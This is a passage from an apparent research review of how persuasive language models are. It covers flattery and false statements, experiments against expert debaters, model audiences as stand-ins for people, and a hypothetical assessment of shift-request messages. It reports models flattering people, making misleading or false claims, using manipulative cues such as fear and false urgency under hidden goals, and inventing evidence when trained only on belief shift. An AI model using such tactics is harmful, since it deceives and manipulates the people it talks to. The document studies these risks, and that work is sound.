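The column for models combines two quite different models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in only 8%. Models used more mathematics when assigned to argue for the right answer, and more acknowledgment when assigned the wrong one. Even when defending the right answer, people made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

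### Odds ratios

Jones and colleagues report the link between each strategy and success as an odds ratio. The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure. If 70 in 100 conversations succeed, the odds are 70/30, or 2.33. An odds ratio of 1.55 multiplies these odds to 3.62, which corresponds to a success rate of 3.62/(1 + 3.62), or 78%. The success rate is therefore 8 percentage points higher, not 55% higher. An odds ratio of 1 means no link, and one below 1 means that the strategy is associated with failure.

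The next table covers conversations in which a model argued against the participant's first answer. The models succeeded in about 70% of these, so the last column shows how each odds ratio in the "alone" column would change a 70% success rate.

| Strategy | Alone | Jointly | In the opening message | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.49 | 78% |
| Misleading statements | 1.51 | 1.58 | Did not predict success | 78% |
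| Authority | 0.56 | Not significant | Did not predict success | 57% |
| Acknowledgment | 0.39 | Not significant | Did not predict success | 48% |

The "alone" analysis examines one strategy at a time, adjusting for whether the assigned answer was true, how confident the participant was beforehand, and which experiment the conversation came from. The joint analysis includes several categories at once, including the participant's disagreement and probing questions. The opening-message analysis uses only the persuader's first message and adjusts for what the participant had just written.

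### Why acknowledgment goes with failure

A persuader can only write "I see why you'd think that, but..." to someone who has expressed a view that needs correcting. A participant who opens with "What do you think?" and accepts the reply gives the persuader little to acknowledge. This difference between participants may explain why acknowledgment looks like a serious mistake when considered alone.

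Suppose a model talks to 200 people, and acknowledging a person's view has no effect on whether they are persuaded. The model persuades 50% of the 100 people who argue back and 85% of the other 100, who mostly ask questions. It acknowledges the views of 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second.

| | Argued back | Asked questions | Persuaded in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acknowledged their view | 40 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 57 of 100 |
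| Model did not | 10 of 20 | 68 of 80 | 78 of 100 |

The odds are 57/43 with acknowledgment and 78/22 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 0.37. That is almost the figure in the real data, from a strategy that did nothing. (All the counts are invented.)

The real conversations fit this explanation fairly well. Models acknowledged the participant's view more often when the participant had started out disagreeing, and the link between acknowledgement and failure to persuade was no longer significant in the joint analysis. Both findings also held for appeals to authority. These appeared in so few conversations that the estimate for them is imprecise, but there is no sign that they helped.

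The joint analysis could also adjust too much. If "I see why you'd think that" encourages people to defend their view, their disagreement is partly a result of the acknowledgment, and adjusting for that disagreement would hide some of the harm. Only an experiment that assigned the acknowledgment could rule this out.

Conceding is a more extreme case. Models succeeded in 71% of these conversations when they held their position and 8% when they conceded. A persuader who concedes has usually already lost, so this gap doesn't show that conceding is an ineffective strategy.

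### How good is the evidence on flattery?

Flattery could have the opposite problem. The instructions to GPT-5.5 give "you're spot on!" as an example of flattery, and people tend to say that to someone who has just agreed with them. Praise late in a conversation may therefore be a sign that the persuader has already changed the other person's mind.

The analysis of opening messages deals with much of this problem. The participant always wrote first, so the persuader's first message could respond to only one message. The analysis adjusts for that message's length, whether the participant disagreed or probed in it, and whether it was a statement or a question. Flattery still predicted success, with its highest odds ratio of the three. But the adjustment can't capture every difference between messages. "I think it's A?" and "It's A" both state a position, but the first writer sounds easier to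 persuade and may also attract more encouragement. Jones and colleagues say that establishing an effect would require random assignment.

Flattery can't explain much of the difference between models and people, even if it works. GPT-5 flattered participants in about 8% of its conversations and beat the human persuaders by 18 percentage points. Even if flattery had determined the outcome of every conversation in which GPT-5 used it, it would account for less than half of the lead.

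Misleading statements also predicted success in two of the analyses, but coders agreed poorly on what counts as misleading. The category also includes telling the participant to pick the wrong answer without giving a reason, so bluntness could explain part of the link. Persuaders misled people without also making false statements in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, so the two are hard to study separately.

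### Which participants changed their minds

Participants' confidence mattered in every experiment. In the combined analysis, each additional 10 points of initial confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, multiplied a model's odds of success by about 0.82.

More confident participants were harder to persuade, mainly when their first answer was correct. The predicted rate of successful persuasion fell from 82% at 50 points of confidence to 60% at 90 points for participants who were initially correct, but only from 83% to 77% for those who were initially wrong.

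People who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation. Participants who rated themselves as knowing more about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, although they answered slightly more questions correctly at the start.

In the third experiment, the adviser's record made a significant difference only among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation. An adviser that had been right four times persuaded 67% of them on the last question, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 21%. The same strategy can therefore look strong or weak depending on who hears it and what they know about the persuader.

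### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people in the UK to chat with a model or a human who tried to persuade them, or to have a neutral chat with a model as a control. Three of the four experiments covered ten policy positions of the kind that might come up in an election, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The models were instructed to provide information, which was the best strategy in the Levers study.

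The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the ten positions themselves.

| Human persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation | Effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None required | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
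| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | At least a semifinal in a major international competition, and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same debaters after 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the model, read its prompt, and see both how far each of their own conversations had moved the participant and what the model would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The table may understate how useful the coaching was, because the 4.6-point lead is based on the models' average across three experiments. The lead was 6.0 points when measured against the models in the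 debaters' own first experiment.

No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average. The models' lead was larger among participants who initially disagreed with the position. Of these participants, 48% supported the position after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

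### Human length and speed

The models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a condition in which models had to write about as much as debaters, at about the same speed. This removed the models' advantage over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted models did 4.2 points better than the restricted ones.

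The researchers randomised the restriction, so the result is good evidence that something about length and speed matters. They attribute the difference to the number of fact-checkable claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. But shorter messages also leave less room for examples, reassurance and answers to objections, and slower replies give participants more time to think of counter-arguments. The experiment did not test these changes separately.

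The evidence linking the number of claims to persuasion is correlational. Across 13 groups of conversations, such as those with each type of persuader, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). After adjusting for the number of claims, the difference in persuasive effect between models and people was no longer significant. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

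Accuracy seemed to matter little to persuasion. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (R² = 0.75). Participants also hardly noticed false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders also reported relying more on stories, the participant's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. That comparison depends on the persuaders' own descriptions, and they may have turned to stories when facts weren't persuading the participant.

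### Donations and the months afterwards

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or, in the control group, to a model about a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per participant and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, but the larger difference was in how much the donors gave.

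Claude had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, while the canvassers could use their own methods. Claude raised more than the canvassers, but the experiment doesn't show how much the instructed strategy contributed, because no version of Claude asked for money without it.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The models were still 1.5 points ahead. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

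This follow-up compares persuaders rather than strategies. The strategy that works best immediately after a conversation may not have the most lasting effect, so a link between flattery and an immediate change of answer is weak evidence about what people will believe a year later.

### Words that express conviction

Models may also persuade by sounding certain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human persuader argue for right and wrong answers in a quiz. Participants chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a person. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%).

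The researchers counted maximizers (such as "completely" and "totally"), boosters (strong but not absolute words, such as "deeply") and hedges (such as "maybe") in the chats. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of Claude's lead could be attributed to its use of each kind of word. For maximizers, they multiplied how much more often Claude used them by how strongly they predicted success, which gave about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly a fifth of the lead. They detected no contribution from boosters or hedges.

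Random assignment supports only one of the two factors in that multiplication. Participants were randomly assigned to Claude or a person, so the greater use of maximizers can be attributed to Claude. But the maximizers themselves were not randomly assigned, and a persuader might write "absolutely" mainly to people who are nearly convinced. Liu and colleagues also caution that maximizers may stand in for other features of Claude's writing.

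Length is an obvious candidate explanation. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, while people wrote 14. With all the measures in one analysis, the estimate for length was 4.8 points, three times the estimate for maximizers, but it was too imprecise to be significant (−1.4 to 10.9). This result is not evidence that maximizers mattered and length didn't.

Two other results count against the idea that models are generally more persuasive because they sound certain. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. In the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models used fewer maximizers and boosters than people, and that adjusting for these words and for hedges did not reduce the models' lead. Sounding certain may help in a quiz, where the participant mostly wants to know which answer is right, but models can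 evidently be more persuasive than people without relying on these words.

### Do more manipulative cues bring more success?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a model that manipulates more often also persuades more. They ran experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. A second group talked to it when it had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive and had no instruction to manipulate. A third group read cards with one-sided information.

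The eight cues included appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, and "othering and maligning", which means turning people against a group. In the policy conversations, a model judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses written with the manipulative instructions and 8.8% of those written without them. Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did. They did not differ significantly from each other, even though the manipulative instructions more than tripled the share of responses with cues.

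The manipulative instructions did, however, do more to strengthen people's existing preferences about investments and to reverse their preferences about supplements. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues caused these differences.

Among individual cues, appeals to fear or guilt tended to accompany less successful conversations, while othering and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings tended to accompany more successful ones. The result for guilt resembles the one from the charity conversations, and the same doubt about cause and effect applies. These correlations are also exploratory and were not corrected for the number of comparisons.

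The frequency of cues is still worth measuring, because a model's attempt to frighten people is objectionable even if they ignore it. But the count shows only how often cues appear, so a developer who cut it by two-thirds couldn't assume that the model had become less persuasive.

### Do claim counts make strategy categories redundant?

Coding strategies may still be worthwhile even though the number of claims predicts persuasion so well, because the figure of 89% describes averages for 13 groups and does little to explain why one conversation succeeded and another failed. A group of models also differs from a group of people in many ways, and anything that increases along with the number of claims would fit the averages nearly as well.

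A simple count of claims also doesn't easily explain why the restricted models and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The models made about 12 claims per conversation, while the debaters made fewer than five, judging from the reported rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, after coaching. The debaters must have been doing something else that made up for the difference, and using a list of strategies is one way to identify it.

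A count also treats all facts alike. In the petition experiments described earlier, facts about the issue raised support but had the least effect on signatures. "Four million children live in poverty" and "Petitions with 10,000 signatures get a government response" each count as one claim, but the reader learns what signing would do only from the second. The type of information may matter more than the amount when the aim is to get someone to act.

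Some strategies contain no claims that a fact-checker could look up. Examples are flattery ("You're really sharp") and the offer of two January shifts in the clinic message, which may be the main reason the colleague agrees. Jones and colleagues did not adjust for the number of claims, so their results can't show whether flattery makes a message that is already full of facts more persuasive.

Category labels that mark a strategy only as present or absent ignore quantity, so a message with one calculation gets the same label as a message with six. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) partly avoids this problem by having GPT-5.2 rate the prominence of ten strategies in each of 4,790 political conversations on a scale from 1 to 5.

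An experiment could settle some of this by having a model make either 5 or 20 claims and either compliment the participant's reasoning in its first message or not. If compliments helped as much with 20 claims as with 5, researchers would need to record both compliments and the number of claims. If compliments helped only with 5 claims, the number of claims might be enough for long messages but not for short ones.

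## Language models as stand-ins for the audience

The largest experiments on persuasion strategies needed nearly 77,000 people to detect differences of a few points. Many researchers therefore use a model audience, a language model that stands in for human readers. This is much cheaper, but the results are evidence of a message's effect on people only if the model reacts roughly as they do.

### Role-play and prediction

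In one design, the model takes the reader's place. A researcher asks how strongly it agrees with a claim, shows it a persuasive message, asks again, and treats the difference as the message's effect. In the other design, the model predicts how a person would react, or which of two messages would persuade them.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* compares role-play with prediction on the same texts. It pairs 3,016 ChangeMyView replies that changed the original poster's mind with 3,016 from the same discussions that didn't. Eight models read each reply separately. Playing the poster, a model answered yes or no when asked whether the reply had changed its view. As an observer, it predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

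All eight models judged fewer replies persuasive as observers than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies as the poster, but predicted success for only about 20% as an observer. The correct figure was 50% in both cases. The paper suggests that role-play encourages sycophancy, because the argument reaches the model as a message from a user, and models tend to agree with users.

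### Can a model tell which message worked?

When the models played the poster, they agreed only slightly with the real posters. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, and the models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models agreed more with one another (kappa 0.19 to 0.55), so a majority vote among several of them would probably keep many of their shared errors.

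These figures look worse than they are, because one poster's reaction depends partly on chance. The poster may have skimmed a good reply, or been persuaded by it only after further discussion. Other people would often predict the reaction wrongly too, but the paper doesn't measure how often.

*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are better at detecting winning arguments if they consider persuasion strategies first. It also used pairs of ChangeMyView replies, one successful and one not. When shown both replies together, models tended to pick the second regardless of content, so the researchers had them score each reply separately.

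The model assessed each reply on six strategies: attacking someone's reputation, distraction, manipulative wording, simplification, justification, and calls to act or think in a certain way. For each strategy, it described how the reply used it and then gave a persuasiveness score from 1 to 10. The researchers combined the six scores either by averaging them or with a small neural network trained on pairs in which the successful reply was known. The table shows how often each method picked the successful reply in 807 test pairs.

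| Model | Single score, reply only | Best prompt without strategies | Average of six strategy scores | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 59.5% | 60.7% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.8% | 60.7% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 62.0% | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.1% | 61.5% | 61.8% | 62.7% |
| o3 | 55.5% | 60.4% | 60.6% | 64.5% |

Averaging the strategy scores beat the best simpler prompt by only about half a percentage point across the five models, and the trained network beat it by about 2.3 points. With 807 pairs, chance could move a result by about 3 points either way, although the network improved on the simpler prompts for every model. Most of the network's gain came from learning which replies had persuaded real people. Showing the model the original post along with the reply helped more than either method, raising the score by 3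 to 6 points over showing the reply alone.

The network's advantage looks much larger on the charity conversations from *Persuasion for Good*, where its typical error in predicting donations was 4.6, against 102 for the better of two simple prompts. But the network was trained on real donations, and the prompted models evidently predicted amounts that were far too high. Always guessing the average donation would probably have beaten the prompts too.

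If these accuracies carried over to a writer's own drafts, a model would pick the better of two drafts about 6 times in 10, compared with 5 by chance. That is useful when the check is nearly free, but the model's picks are far too inaccurate to establish that one strategy works better than another.

### Emotion and credibility

The paper sorts persuasion strategies by Aristotle's three appeals. The table compares the share of replies that changed the poster's mind with the share that models accepted when they played the poster. The two shares differed most for replies that appealed only to emotion.

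| Appeals in the reply | Share of all replies | People persuaded | Models persuaded (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 1.0% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility only | 0.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Emotion and credibility | At most 1.5% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Logic, emotion and credibility | 15.2% | 57.1% | 65.9% |

The first row covers only about 60 replies, so the true figure for people could be from about 30% to 54%. The 9-point gap in the last row is smaller, but it is based on about 900 replies. The paper concludes that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility.

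Further evidence suggests that model audiences may overrate credibility. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that people changed their views less when a persuader relied more on credibility, both in 32 conversations with GPT-5 and in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. This link is only a correlation, and they found no clear link for logic or emotion.

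Models also differ in how they respond to the same strategy. In one set of comparisons in *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), the share of runs with a lasting change of stance rose from 46% at baseline to 75% with endorsement by an authority for GPT-4.1 nano, but fell from 75% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B. Each percentage appears to be based on only 28 runs.

The result for emotion may depend on the format. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with a model, and their emotional appeals and personal stories were the most likely to shift its stance. This is compatible with the ChangeMyView result, because the study compared strategies with one another rather than models with people. A model could respond to emotion more than to logic and still respond to emotion less than a person would.

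Some smaller features of wording were also associated with different results for people and models. Replies that introduced new vocabulary were more likely to persuade people (odds ratio 1.15) but less likely to persuade models (0.91). Words such as "we" and "our" had no detectable association with persuading people, but replies that used them were less likely to persuade models (0.90). A writer who revised a message to persuade a model might therefore remove friendly wording and repeat more of what the reader had already said.

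### Different audiences, different winners

A persuader's score depends heavily on which model is used as the audience. Cheng and You had DeepSeek-R1 write one message to each of three models, which rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7. Support rose by 0.23 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.71 for Qwen2.5 7B and 1.48 for Mistral 7B. An untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised Mistral's support by 1.21 points, about five times the increase that the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 produced in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores are therefore comparable only when the audience model is the same.

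Even with the same audience, the ranking of persuaders may be wrong. Moore and colleagues included a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" along with the proposition. With an ordinary model as the audience, this persuader ranked second of six, ahead of four leading models. In one case, repetition raised the audience's support for a proposition about internet censorship from 3 to 92 out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3.

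The researchers also built an audience that stores probabilities for several related beliefs and adjusts them after each argument. Repetition ranked last among the strategies with this audience. Moore and colleagues didn't test repetition on people, but in the quiz experiments described earlier, messages that only named an answer did much worse than conversations.

Differences between tasks add to the problem. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests of persuasion on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Across the eight tests with reliable scores, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Part of the disagreement came from refusals, which counted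 as zero, so a model can score low because it refused to manipulate someone, even if it was able to.

### Training persuaders on a model's reactions

Cheng and You also used a model audience to train a persuader. The small Llama model wrote messages to Llama 3.1 8B, and training reinforced those that raised its support. In three-round conversations, the average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. With the same training method, the gain also rose from 1.34 to 1.67 with Mistral and from 0.80 to 0.86 with Qwen. The persuader had therefore learned more than the quirks of one audience, though it may have learned quirks that the three models share.

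The researchers had 45 people read 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B. The readers judged that Llama's support had moved in a reasonable direction 77% of the time after the first round and 85% after the third. Llama's reactions therefore looked plausible to people, but the researchers didn't measure whether the same messages changed the readers' own minds.

The prompts are another likely reason the persuaders relied so much on evidence. They told the audience to be "fully rational" and not easily manipulated, and told the persuader that information was its only means of influence. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) replaced a rational bot with human targets in its second experiment, partly because people might respond to appeals to emotion or authority.

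A model audience also can't easily tell real evidence from invented evidence if it can't look things up. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained persuaders only on how far they shifted an audience's beliefs, mainly using cases from historical London criminal trials with a fixed set of evidence. This training substantially increased several misaligned strategies, including making up evidence. A developer who saw only the rising scores might think the model had become better at arguing.

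### Changing only the politeness

Model audiences are most useful for isolating the effect of a change in wording, because researchers can replay the same conversation to a model that has no memory of the previous version. Li and colleagues saved 30 games of Werewolf at the start of each in-game day, rewrote one player's messages, and replayed the day. In each replay, the rewritten messages were all blunt, all friendly (positive politeness), or a mixture that depended on whether the speaker trusted the listener. The experiment's 2,890 replays cost about $160.

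They also replayed each day without rewriting anything, and 16% of the other players' votes still changed. Without this control, they could have mistaken the model's randomness for an effect of politeness. The share of changed votes under the four politeness settings differed from the control by between −1.4 and +1.0 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. No setting changed trust scores by more than 0.01 points beyond the control, on a scale of 1 to 10.

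This is good evidence that blunt and friendly wording had nearly the same effect on one DeepSeek model in one game, but we can infer little about people from it, because a model playing a villager may have no face to protect.

### Checking a model audience against people

A model audience can pass a general test of realism and still give wrong results about persuasion strategies. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of models' results with those of 156 earlier experiments. (This is Jessica Hullman, not the Hullman who studied message design logics.) Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The real differences between persuasion strategies are often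 small, so a test on a model audience could easily show a difference between strategies when there isn't one.

Hullman and colleagues think that simulated participants are useful for exploration, such as deciding which of 50 drafts to test on people. To support a firm claim about an effect, they recommend calibration, which combines a human sample with a larger simulated one. In its simplest form:

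corrected effect = model effect in the large sample − (model effect − human effect in the shared sample)

In an invented example, an offer of two January shifts raises agreement by 15 percentage points among 50,000 simulated colleagues. The researcher also tests the offer on 2,000 real colleagues and simulates each of them. The offer raises agreement by 5 points among these real colleagues and 14 points among their simulated counterparts. The simulation overstates the effect by 9 points, so the corrected estimate is 15 − 9 = 6 points. The correction works only if the real colleagues are representative of the people the researcher wants to know about.

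Calibration does little to reduce the number of human participants a study needs if the model predicts people's answers badly. Even with the best weighting and unlimited simulated answers, the reduction, as a share of participants, is roughly the square of the correlation between the model's answers and people's. Treating GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 as a correlation gives a reduction of about 3%, so a study that needed 1,000 people would still need about 970. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the number by about half.

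Moore and colleagues offer a partial template for checking a model audience. They matched simulated readers with held-out people who had similar starting beliefs, then compared the two groups' beliefs after the conversation. They also measured how much similar people differed, which gives a realistic standard for the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the audience with explicit beliefs, 0.145 for the ordinary model and 0.151 for a similar person.

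By that measure, the ordinary model looks just as good a stand-in for people, even though repetition easily persuaded the same kind of audience. The test used only 76 people and one proposition, and it didn't check whether the audience could tell a good strategy from a bad one. The audience with explicit beliefs also scored higher for human-likeness (81 against 65 out of 100), but another language model gave those scores.

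A more convincing check would randomly assign the same strategies to people and to the model audience, using messages that nobody had used to adjust the model. It would include weak messages, such as bare repetition, and pairs of strategies that work equally well on people. The model audience would pass if it reproduced the differences between strategies, and showed no difference where people showed none, about as well as a second group of people did.

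The check should also compare the model's answer with the outcome that matters, which in the clinic example is what real colleagues do when asked to work on Saturday. This is necessary because a model playing the colleague can agree without giving up a weekend with children, as a real colleague might have to.

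## A worked assessment of a model's persuasive messages

Suppose a company wants its rota software to draft shift-swap requests and needs to know whether a particular language model writes them well. The assessment below is hypothetical, and all its results are invented.

### The situations and the writers

Every writer works from a brief about a clinic worker who wants time off on a Saturday in December and asks one colleague to cover. The briefs describe eight situations, which vary three things that matter in politeness theory: whether the colleague is a friend or a near stranger, whether the colleague is senior or junior to the worker, and whether the favour is to cover the last hour of the shift or the whole day.

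In the brief, the writer has a family lunch, can work up to two extra shifts in January, and wants to stay on good terms with the colleague. If nobody covers the shift, the clinic will stay open and move ten appointments to Monday. It would therefore be false to write, as in sentence 5 of the original clinic message, that the clinic will close and thirty patients will lose their appointments. In about half the briefs, the colleague is leaving the clinic on 31 December, so an offer of January shifts is worthless to them.

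The model writes 25 messages for each situation, 200 in all, each in a new conversation. The prompt doesn't mention strategies, because the company wants to know which ones the model chooses. The prompt has several wordings, since real users would phrase it in different ways and a single wording might produce 25 nearly identical messages.

The company also pays 200 shift workers to write one message each, with a bonus if their reader agrees. Without the bonus, a poor result for the human writers might only mean that they hadn't tried. In their contests with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly paid debaters an average of about £8.50 per conversation for their persuasiveness relative to the model.

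If the model refuses to write a message, the company reports the refusal separately instead of counting it as a failed attempt. In one automated test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, models had to argue for false claims, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Its overall score was therefore low, but when it argued as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models.

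### Scoring presence and fit

Coders look for six features, which the company defines by what the message contains.

| Feature | Counts as present if the message... | In the original clinic message? |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | describes something good about the reader | Yes |
| Burden | mentions what the favour would cost the reader | Yes |
| Reason | explains why the writer wants the time off | No |
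| Offer | promises something in return | Yes |
| Consequence | describes what happens if nobody agrees (coders also note who would suffer and who would cause it) | Yes |
| Way out | tells the reader that they can refuse | No |

Two models from different developers code every message, and people code a sample without knowing who wrote each message. The company reports kappa for each feature.

Fit has two scores, and both must be final before any reader replies. For the first, a panel of shift workers reads the description of the colleague and rates the message as too blunt, about right or too elaborate. For the second, the company checks whether the model softens its requests more for senior colleagues and larger favours, as politeness theory predicts. The second score is needed because a model could get good ratings on average while writing the same mildly polite message every time.

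The second score measures how the message handles competing goals. Trained raters record whether it drops a goal, keeps the goals in separate parts, or integrates them, and whether any part undermines another. The company compares integration scores only for the whole-day requests, where the goals compete, because a plain question is fine for a small favour.

### Why one message per strategy is not enough

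Suppose the company tested offers by writing one message with an offer and one without. The message with the offer might also sound friendlier. Testing both messages on more readers would give a more precise estimate of how much they differ in persuasiveness, but no better idea of whether offers work.

Jackson and Jacobs (1983) argued in *Generalizing about Messages* that researchers should instead use several messages as instances of each treatment, count the differences between those messages as a source of random variation, and pay attention to how they sample messages. This summary of their argument comes from Brashers and Jackson (1999), *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*.

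Ignoring the variation between messages can be very misleading. Suppose that two strategies are equally good, but individual messages differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. Readers' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 1,200 people read messages using each strategy. A test at the 5% level that treats all readers as independent would report a significant difference about 70% of the time with one message per strategy, and about 18% of the time with 20 messages per strategy.

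The researcher Morley proposed that researchers keep running single-message studies and pool them later in meta-analyses. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* (1988) argues in response that designs with many messages are more dependable, efficient and practical. These designs are even more practical now because a model can write 200 messages in minutes, although comparing them with human writing still requires 200 messages from people.

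### How many readers?

The company first has to choose the smallest difference it wants to detect. It could use 2.3 points, roughly how far the information prompt outperformed the plain prompt in the Levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues. That study measured agreement with political positions, so the figure is only a guide to what is realistic for shift requests.

Each reader sees one message, chosen at random, and rates how likely they would be to agree on a scale from 0 to 100. Assume that the ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2.3 points at the 5% level, each arm (the group of readers assigned to one type of writer) needs:

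readers per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference² = 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 5.29 ≈ 1,200

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The calculation assumes that readers are independent, but people who read the same message share its strengths and weaknesses. If k people read each message, the company has to multiply the number of readers by:

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variation in readers' ratings that comes from which message they read. The next table assumes ρ = 0.02, which matches the 2.8-point differences between messages in the example above.

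| Messages per arm | Readers per arm | Readers per message |
|---|---|---|
| One for every reader | 1,200 | 1 |
| 200 | 1,320 | 7 |
| 100 | 1,530 | 15 |
| 50 | 2,210 | 44 |
| 30 | 5,570 | 186 |
| 20 | No number is enough | |

The last row follows from the small number of messages. Even if the company knew exactly how persuasive each one was, 20 messages would be too few to show reliably that one writer's messages were 2.3 points better in general.

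The company would need a pilot study to estimate ρ and the standard deviation. Dementaviciute and colleagues piloted each of their tests on five models with 20 items. They used the variation to calculate how many items they needed, and multiplied that number by 1.5 where resources allowed.

With 1,320 readers per arm, only 165 see each of the eight situations. In a single situation, the test can therefore detect only differences of about 6.5 points or more between two writers, so the company shouldn't conclude much if the model does slightly worse with junior strangers, for example. Yes-or-no answers would need far more readers. If about 35% of readers agree, the standard deviation is about 48 points, and detecting a difference of 2.3 percentage points would take about 6,750 independent readers per arm.

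### Matching the length

If the model's messages average 200 words and the shift workers' average 60, length might explain most of any difference in agreement, rather than strategy. Longer messages have room for more reasons, but they may annoy someone who is only being asked to cover an hour.

A length-matched arm, in which the model has to keep to the lengths that people used in the same situation, is better than adjusting for length in the analysis. An offer takes up words, so adjusting for the number of words may remove part of the offer's effect. And if nearly all of the model's messages are longer than nearly all of the human ones, the adjustment is mostly guesswork. The company should still keep the arm with unrestricted messages, since those are what users would get, and use the length-matched arm to test whether the model persuades more than people do at the same length. With a bare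 request as a baseline, that makes four arms and 5,280 readers.

A length limit also affects how people rate the messages and the model. When Hackenburg and colleagues held models to human length and speed, participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, and enjoyment fell by about 6, but ratings of how human-like the models seemed rose by 7.5. Length also matters more in some tests than in others. Dementaviciute and colleagues statistically removed the effect of length from an automated test in which models rewrite texts to be more persuasive, and the ranking of models hardly changed (rank correlation ρ = 0.93).

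### Accuracy and later endorsement

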